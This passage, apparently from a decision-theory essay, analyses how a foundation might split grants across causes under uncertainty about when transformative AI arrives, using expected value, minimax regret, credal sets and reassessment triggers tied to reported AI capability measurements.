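The trustees also have to decide how quickly to spend. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, built a model for his own donor-advised fund, an account for money a donor has already committed to charity. He assumes his money will stop mattering after the singularity, his term for the arrival of radically powerful AI. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. The effects of early donations can compound, and later donations benefit from better information, so a donor who can't tell which matters more has reason to spread donations out.

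Suppose the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. Dickens plans half the fund for each case. The first half pays out 10% of the whole fund a year for five years, and the other half pays out 5% a year for ten, so he gives 15% a year for five years and then 5%. More generally, if $P(t)$ is the probability of arrival in year $t$, the donation in year $T$ is

$$d(T) = \sum_{t \ge T} \frac{P(t)}{t}.$$

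With a median wait of seven years, Dickens calculates a first donation of about 20% of the fund, followed by smaller ones. A donor who was certain of seven years would give only 14%. The first donation is the average of $1/t$, where $t$ is the wait in years, and short waits raise that average more than long ones lower it.

For the foundation's forecast, with late arrival in 2070, the formula gives 18.5 million dollars in 2027 and a total of 54 million by the end of 2031. Trustees who choose causes by expected value would put that 54 million into A and, if AI still hadn't arrived, the remaining 46 million into B. The result would be close to the one-time minimax regret split of 56 to 44, but only by coincidence.

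Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, because even the absence of a singularity is information, but this is easy to get wrong. In the five-or-ten case, a donor learns nothing in the first four years, since arrival was never possible then. Yet a donor who reapplies the formula each year to the remaining money will give 21% of the original fund in the fifth year and have only 15% left for the last five years, instead of the planned 25%. This happens because the donor divides the remaining money equally between the two dates each time, although the share meant for the ten-year case should by then be larger. The donor can avoid this by keeping a separate account for each possible date.

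Dickens leaves out several things on purpose, including investment returns, a gradual transition and any explicit comparison of giving now with giving later. Returns could matter a great deal. If a grant does equal good whenever the trustees make it, and none after arrival, holding a dollar for a year is worthwhile when

$$(1 + r)(1 - q) > 1,$$

where $r$ is the return and $q$ the chance of arrival during the year. Dickens generally assumes a real return of 5%, which he thinks would barely change his results. At that rate waiting pays only if $q$ is below 4.8%, and the foundation's forecast puts 6% on 2027. A commenter suggested that funds specialising in AI might return 50-100% a year. At 50%, waiting pays whenever $q$ is below a third, so the foundation would make no grants at all for ten years.

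Dickens replied that everyone can see these funds' past success, so prices should already reflect it. He added that stocks which do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. The objection seems right as a default, and a foundation that withheld all its grants because of a few good years would be taking a very large risk. Another commenter expects other people's donations to AI work to grow as wealth and awareness increase, which is a reason to give sooner.

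### Whether split spending teaches anything

Manski gives another reason to split a budget, which is that a planner can learn from the results how to spend the rest. Suppose that x-pox, the invented disease in his example, strikes in two waves. If the health agency gives each of the two treatments to half of the first wave, half of those patients die, but the agency learns which treatment works and can save everyone in the second wave.

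His adaptive minimax regret rule applies the same idea year by year. In the school example, the summer programme starts with 32.5% of pupils. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first year of high school. The programme's average must therefore lie between 0.9 and 3.9 years, against 2.7 for the existing curriculum, and the share for the next group of pupils becomes

$$\frac{3.9 - 2.7}{3.9 - 0.9} = 40\%.$$

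As more results come in, the share rises to 50%, then 70%. After four years, the district learns that the programme's average is 3.1 and gives the programme to every pupil. Under this rule, the district never sacrifices one year's pupils for later ones, because each group gets the minimax regret split for what the district knows at the time.

Giving 56% to A and 44% to B would not help the foundation learn when AI will arrive, because that date doesn't depend on which causes the foundation supports. Trustees who put everything into B would find out just as soon, and at no cost, that AI had not arrived by 2032. A grant that pays for information directly, such as better measurement of AI capabilities, is an exception, but the trustees can make that grant without splitting the rest of the budget.

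The foundation can learn about the payoffs by splitting its spending. After three years of grants, it may know whether safety researchers can absorb the money and whether B's new field is attracting good people. But Manski warns that short studies often measure a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as test scores in place of later achievement, and the foundation's early results would all be substitutes. It can't find out whether A is worth 100 if AI arrives early until AI arrives. There is also no control group. Manski makes a similar point about carbon emissions, where governments can vary their policies but everyone shares one climate.

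### Triggers for reassessment

The trustees can also watch for signs that arrival is near. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers in advance for revising the assumptions behind long timelines. Their two examples are AI systems showing that they can complete multi-week software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The evidence available by October 2026 did not clearly show that AI had met the software trigger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The trigger's two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 2.3 doublings above 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, models would reach 80 hours at 50%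 reliability in early 2027. At 80% reliability, the record in May was 3.1 hours, and models would reach 80 hours at the end of 2027 if progress continued at the same rate. The trustees should therefore specify a success rate in the trigger. They also need a better test, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AI could therefore meet the trigger without METR being able to confirm it.

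Whether the research trigger has been met depends on what counts as automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. AI has passed the 50% mark by share of code written, but is about halfway there by share of work led. Anthropic reported both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%.

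In a less favourable outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The research trigger has therefore probably not fired, but a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is a good reason to check more than once a year.

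Sarma and colleagues caution against letting such indicators set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. Early in 2026, their own list of indicators gave FrontierMath as a test on which models were still well below experts, but by September the best score was 94%. A sensible trigger would require the board to meet and revise its probability, without fixing the grant in advance.

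The trustees can estimate beforehand how much a trigger should change their probability of early arrival. Suppose they think the software trigger has an 80% chance of firing within two years if arrival is early and a 20% chance if it is late. If their initial probability of early arrival is 0.6, and the passage of time is ignored, it rises to 0.86 if the trigger fires and falls to 0.27 if it doesn't. The lower figure is well below the threshold for switching to B, and non-arrival alone would take about seven and a half years to bring the probability that low. Both RAND examples are about evidence for short timelines, so trustees who use them should also agree on how long the indicators can go without firing before they reassess whether arrival will be late.

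### Why a board may abandon its own plan

If trustees maximize expected value, a plan they make in 2027 will still be the best plan in 2032, provided that they update the same forecast and events don't change the payoffs. Under rules based on regret or credal sets, the plan may no longer be best even when those conditions hold, a problem known as dynamic inconsistency. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) traces this problem to the loss of options and the arrival of new information.

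Losing an option could by itself make the foundation abandon its plan, because minimax regret without splitting selects C from all three options but B once A is gone. Suppose the safety researchers under A will take other jobs unless the board hires them this year. The board lets them go, intending to fund C next year, and then funds B instead, although it has learned nothing new about AI.

Hayashi's general remedy is backward induction. This year's board predicts what next year's board will do and compares only the results that would actually follow. Letting the researchers go would lead to B, whose largest regret against A is 90, while A's largest regret against B is 70, so the board hires the researchers. This protects it from surprise, but the board still can't get C, the option it wanted.

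Halpern and Leung suggest continuing to count lost options when calculating regret. Next year's board would then still measure B and C against A, get regrets of 90 and 55, and fund C as planned. They use the same idea to explain procrastination. A student decides to play today and study tomorrow. The next day, she compares studying only with playing, and plays again. If she also measured her regret against having studied on both days, she would study. Halpern and Leung prove that this remedy always prevents reversals when the chooser learns nothing along the way.

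Once information arrives, it is no longer enough. The credal-set rule that maximises the lowest expected value has the same weakness even though it doesn't use regret. Suppose the trustees hold a reserve until 2032, and it will do no good if AI arrives before then. Under a forecast $p$, half the probability of early arrival falls before 2032. If A's share of the reserve is $x$, its expected value per full budget is

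$$\frac{p}{2}(10 + 90x) + (1-p)(90 - 70x).$$

With $p$ between 0.2 and 0.7, the worst-case value is highest when $x$ is 74%. If 2032 comes without AI, the updated range is 0.11 to 0.54, and the same rule gives A 50%. In 2027 the trustees were guarding against the forecast of 0.7, under which they had a 35% chance of never using the reserve. They put extra money into A because it does best under that forecast if they do get to spend the reserve. Once 2032 has come without AI, they no longer face that risk, so they no longer have that reason to favour A.

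The remedy is to use a rectangular credal set, in which any view about the next period can be combined with any view about later ones. The economists Epstein and Schneider proved that this prevents reversals for worst-case expected value, and Hayashi proved a similar result for regret when the options stay the same. The foundation's set would have to include a forecast that gives AI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 but, if it doesn't, only an 11% chance over the following five years. The 2027 plan would then also be 50%. A forecaster is unlikely to hold that view, so the trustees would have to add a forecast they don't believe to keep their plans consistent. Halpern and Leung note that rectangularity often fails in practice.

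Hayashi also shows that no adjustment of this kind can make regret fully consistent. If a regret-based chooser must never reverse a plan because of new information or lost options, they have to maximise expected value with a single forecast from the second period onwards. This result assumes that the chooser ignores options that are no longer available, an assumption Halpern and Leung drop.

The drawback of dropping it is that next year's board would let researchers it can no longer hire influence its choice between B and C, much as people let money they have already spent influence what they do next. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating aversion to ambiguity as rational leads to sensitivity to sunk costs and to avoiding information, which most economists would consider absurd. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that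 these effects come from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are ambiguous.

The reserve is an example of such a trade-off. Judged from 2027, the 74% plan guarantees an expected value of 38.3 and the 50% plan 35.8, so the first board would give up as much as 2.5 units to bind its successor. That makes sense if the trustees accept the rule they used in 2027, but it is odd to want to bind a successor who will know more. The usual way to bind a later board is a multi-year grant, and B needs such grants anyway because few people will build a new field on one year's funding. But these grants would also stop the board from moving money into A if a trigger fired in 2029.

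## What each rule recommends and what it loses when the forecast is wrong

Suppose the trustees' best forecast is a 0.6 probability of early arrival, and returns are proportional to spending. Depending on the rule, A then gets between half the budget and all of it, and B gets the rest. The last column shows what each rule selects if the foundation must fund only one kind of work.

| Rule | A's share of a divided budget | Choice without splitting |
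|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100% | A |
| Info-gap, requirement above 55 and up to 68 | 100% | A |
| Info-gap, requirement of exactly 55 | 50% | A |
| Robust Decision Making, regret of at most 30 | 67% | A |
| Minimax regret | 56% | C |
| Credal set of 0.2-0.7, minimax regret | 52.5% | C |
| Credal set of 0.2-0.7, worst-case expected value | 50% | C |
| Maximin | 50% | C |

Robust Decision Making leaves the final choice to the trustees, so its row shows the allocation that passes in the most arrival years.

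Only expected value and info-gap analysis use the 0.6 forecast. If the forecast fell to 0.3, expected value would move the whole budget from A to B, and so would info-gap analysis at any requirement above 55 that B could meet. At a requirement of exactly 55, info-gap analysis would still select the even split, but if the budget could not be split, it would switch from A to B. The other rows would stay the same.

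The rules that divide the budget recommend similar splits, but much of that similarity comes from the invented payoffs. A and B each change by 80 units between the two dates, and the two possible mistakes lose similar amounts, 90 and 70. If B kept 40 units instead of 10 after early arrival, minimax regret would give A 46% of the budget, maximin 38%, and minimax regret over the credal set only 32%.

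### When the probability is wrong

A forecast of 0.6 is wrong here if today's evidence supports a different probability. The arrival date can't prove the forecast right or wrong, because AI would arrive late 40% of the time even if 0.6 were exactly right. But the trustees can calculate how much expected value an error would lose. The expected values of A and B differ by $|160p - 70|$, and an allocation loses that difference multiplied by the share of the budget it gives to the worse option.

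| True probability of early arrival | All to A | 67% to A | 56% to A | 50% to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 13 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 14.7 | 12.4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 36 | 30.4 | 27 |

Giving everything to A is a mistake only if the true probability is below the threshold of 0.4375. The trustees therefore lose nothing if the forecast of 0.6 is too low by any amount or too high by up to 0.16. A downward revision as large as the upward one between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, about 0.16, would lower the forecast to 0.44, barely above the threshold. A slightly larger error would make A the wrong choice, and an error of that size is quite plausible.

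If the forecast is right, the trustees can expect 11.4 units less from the 56/44 split than the 68 they could expect from A alone. That is a loss of about a sixth, equivalent to losing 17 million dollars. But the split loses only 12.4 units if the true probability is 0.3, when A alone would lose 22, and 30.4 units if it is 0.1, when A alone would lose 54.

With proportional returns, no amount of doubt about the forecast makes the split better on average than both all-A and all-B. Suppose the probability is either 0.6 or 0.3. The split beats all-A on average once the trustees think 0.3 has more than a 54% chance of being right, but the average probability is then below 0.4375, and giving everything to B is better still. Trustees who want the split need another reason, such as minding one loss of 54 more than two losses of 27.

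Diminishing returns are a better reason. With square-root returns and a forecast of 0.6, expected value gives about 54% to A, 20% to B and 26% to C, while minimax regret gives 42%, 31% and 27%. Choosing the minimax regret allocation loses less than 1 unit out of 93 if the forecast is right. It gains almost 4 units if the true probability is 0.3 and almost 7 if it is 0.1.

*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as trading a small decrease in expected performance for a significant increase in performance in the worst cases. The minimax regret allocation fits that definition if returns follow a square root, since it lowers expected value by about 1% and raises the worst payoff from 81 to 89. With proportional returns, the worst payoff rises much more, from 20 to 51, but expected value falls by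 a sixth, which is hard to call a small decrease.

Caution is also more valuable when a small mistake can trigger a collapse. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a lake that pollution can abruptly ruin once it passes an unknown concentration. They found robust strategies preferable to maximising expected utility under some conditions, including deep uncertainty about catastrophic effects. The foundation's table has no such threshold, because each misplaced million adds the same loss. It would have one if, for example, the AI safety field collapsed whenever its funding dropped below a minimum.

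Protecting against a wrong forecast is hard to justify when the foundation can't split its budget. Minimax regret then selects C, which loses 21 units if the forecast is right and 17.5 if the true probability is 0.3. All-A loses 22 units at 0.3, so by choosing C the trustees would risk 21 units to save 4.5. The case for C seems stronger if the true probability is 0.1, where it saves 21.5 units.

These losses all come from one invented table, but *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* compares two of the rules on random tables with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. Maximin, which here means choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost, gives an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gives 0.329. Minimising expected cost, which uses the probabilities, gives 0.325, so minimax regret loses only 0.004 by ignoring them. However, equally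 likely scenarios suit a rule that ignores probabilities, and the foundation has no reason to think its two arrival dates are equally likely.

### When a payoff is wrong

The trustees could also have the right probability but the wrong payoffs. In the next table, one payoff changes at a time and the probability stays at 0.6.

| True payoff | Expected value | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
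| As in the original table | All to A | 56% A, 44% B | 50% A, 50% B |
| B achieves 40, not 10, if arrival is early | All to A | 46% A, 54% B | 38% A, 62% B |
| A achieves 40, not 20, if arrival is late | All to A | 64% A, 36% B | 57% A, 43% B |
| A achieves 60, not 100, if arrival is early | All to C | 33% B, 67% C | 11% A, 89% C |

B might keep 40 units after early arrival if its new research field produced lasting knowledge, such as which animals feel pain. The threshold probability then rises from 0.44 to 0.54. At a forecast of 0.6, A is still better, but by 8 units instead of 26, and B becomes the better choice if the forecast is more than 0.06 too high. Ord's forecast, equivalent to a probability between 0.52 and 0.59, clearly favours A with the original payoffs, but the new threshold falls within that range.

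Minimax regret now gives A less than half, because missing an early arrival loses 60 and missing a late one still loses 70. If trustees kept the old split, their maximum regret would be 39.4 instead of 32.3.

In the last row, A's early payoff is 60, which could happen if Forethought is right that funders struggle to spend money well in a hurry. C, which was never the best option in the original table, now has the highest expected value at any probability between 0.53 and 0.67, and A receives nothing under minimax regret. C starts to receive money under minimax regret once A's early payoff falls below about 71.

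This error changes the recommendation completely but loses little good. At a probability of 0.6, A is worth 44 and C is worth 47, so trustees who wrongly gave everything to A would lose only 3 units. If the true probability is 0.3, trustees who give everything to A lose 22. It makes more sense to judge an error by how much good it loses than by how much money it moves.

None of the three rules in the table protects the trustees against wrong payoffs, because each treats the payoffs as known. The trustees can add alternative payoffs to the list of states, but only those they have thought of. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* acknowledges that decision theory is not meant to handle possibilities that nobody has imagined.

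### One donor and the whole field

The foundation is rarely the only funder. Suppose others already spend 1,000 million dollars on A and B, 80% of it on A. The field's regret per 100 million dollars is then 56 if arrival is late and 18 if it is early. A donor who wants to minimise the field's largest regret will therefore give only to B. Even if the foundation gives B its entire budget, A's share of the field falls only to 73%. Bringing that share down to 56% would take more than 420 million dollars.

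This conclusion holds only if the foundation compares the field's total with the best the whole field could have done. If it takes the other grants as fixed and considers only what its own money could have achieved, those grants cancel out of the regrets and the rule returns to the 56/44 split. The trustees have to decide whether to limit the field's regret or only the foundation's. The field's total seems the better basis, as long as the trustees can find out what others are funding, because if AI arrives late, the world will be worse off from the whole field's neglect of B.

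Maximizing expected value can lead to the same grant. If returns follow the square root of the field's combined spending, the next dollar does about 24% more good in B than in A at a probability of 0.6, because B has much less money. If returns are proportional to spending, however, what others spend makes no difference, and the rule recommends giving everything to A.

Donors who correct an imbalance without consulting each other can create the opposite imbalance. If ten foundations each give 100 million dollars to B, A's share of the field falls to 40%. The largest regret per 100 million dollars is then 54, barely below the original 56, and it now occurs if transformative AI arrives early.

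The result also depends on which funders the trustees count as part of the field. A may get 80% of the money from a small group of funders who worry about AI, but its share of all philanthropy is far below 56%. A donor who applied minimax regret to all philanthropy would therefore give only to A. Ord's advice also varies by group. He wants governments to do more about early arrival but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on it too heavily.

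The same difficulty arises within a single foundation. *Minimax decision rules* gives an example of two identical projects, each of which adds a cost of 3 in one scenario and avoids a cost of 4 in the other. A planner using minimax regret would approve both projects when considering them separately but only one when considering them together, because doing both has a largest regret of 6 and doing one has a largest regret of 4.

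Suppose the foundation's staff applied the rule separately to a hundred grants of $1 million each, choosing between A and B each time. Every grant would go to A, because A's largest regret is smaller than B's. If C were also available, every grant would go to C. The trustees get the 56/44 split only if they decide on the whole budget at once.

### Grounds for choosing a rule

Expected value is the most coherent of these rules. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third, and with proportional returns it gives the same answer for a hundred small grants as for one large budget. *Minimax decision rules* proves that a regret-based rule can rank two options independently of a third only if it is equivalent to maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. The result covers any rule for three or more options that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets.

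But coherent probabilities can still be bad. A trustee who puts early arrival at 0.99 on a whim is as coherent as one who reaches 0.99 after studying every forecast. Both would give everything to A and would lose 54 units if the true probability were 0.1.

Manski denies that ignoring irrelevant options is a virtue in itself. He notes that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option dominates it. He also values the rule because an option's largest regret measures how much worse a decision can be when the planner doesn't know the true state. These points are a good reply to the charge that the rule is irrational, but people can still manipulate the rule.

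In the earlier example, adding an endowment worth 0 if arrival is early and 150 if it is late made minimax regret switch from C to B. Adding instead a crash programme worth 150 if arrival is early and 0 if it is late makes the rule choose A. The largest regrets are then 70 for A, 140 for B, 105 for C and 90 for the crash programme. *Minimax decision rules* proves that for any option that is better than all the others in some scenario, an adviser can propose an additional option that makes minimax regret choose it.

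Other rules have their own weak points. When the foundation can split its budget, someone who wants A to receive everything could try the following:

| Rule | What would give A the whole budget |
|---|---|
| Expected value | A probability of early arrival above 0.4375 |
| Minimax regret or maximin | Excluding arrival after the middle of 2052 |
| Either credal-set rule | Raising the lower edge of the range to 0.44 |
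| Info-gap analysis, with a forecast of 0.6 | Raising the requirement above 55 |

Outsiders can check some of these inputs more easily than others. They can compare a probability or the edge of a range with published forecasts. A requirement of 56 instead of 55 is much harder to challenge because it reflects a preference. The latest possible arrival date can look like a technical detail even when it determines the result.

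In 2015 the operator of Britain's electricity system, National Grid, used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019-20. It considered 19 scenarios, but *Minimax decision rules* shows that the two most extreme ones alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, provided that none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

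A planner can reduce this problem by ranking scenarios by likelihood without assigning exact probabilities. *Minimax decision rules* suggests treating extreme scenarios as less likely than the main ones they are based on. If the foundation's trustees agreed only that early arrival is at least as likely as late arrival, both credal-set rules would give A the whole budget. If they agreed that late arrival is at most twice as likely as early arrival, minimax regret would give A 84%. Trustees who would never settle on a single probability might accept one of these statements.

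Public bodies also like minimax regret because a fixed procedure without probabilities helps them avoid accusations of favouritism when their decisions can be worth a great deal to particular firms. A private foundation has less need for that protection, but two trustees with opposite forecasts could both accept the 56/44 split without either conceding that the other's forecast is right.

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk*, when no option dominates the others, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. Calling it optimal would require accepting one theory and rejecting all the others, and that claim would be fragile. This applies to the 56/44 split as much as to giving A everything.

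The philosopher John Broome would still have the trustees use expected value, since he advises climate policymakers to keep to it and "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad, discussing his advice, distinguish between a standard that defines the right choice and a procedure that helps people find it. A trustee could accept expected value as the standard but doubt that a divided board will estimate the probability well enough to apply it. That trustee might vote for a fixed split to limit the damage from a bad estimate, while still believing that a board with a reliable forecast should give everything to A or everything to B.
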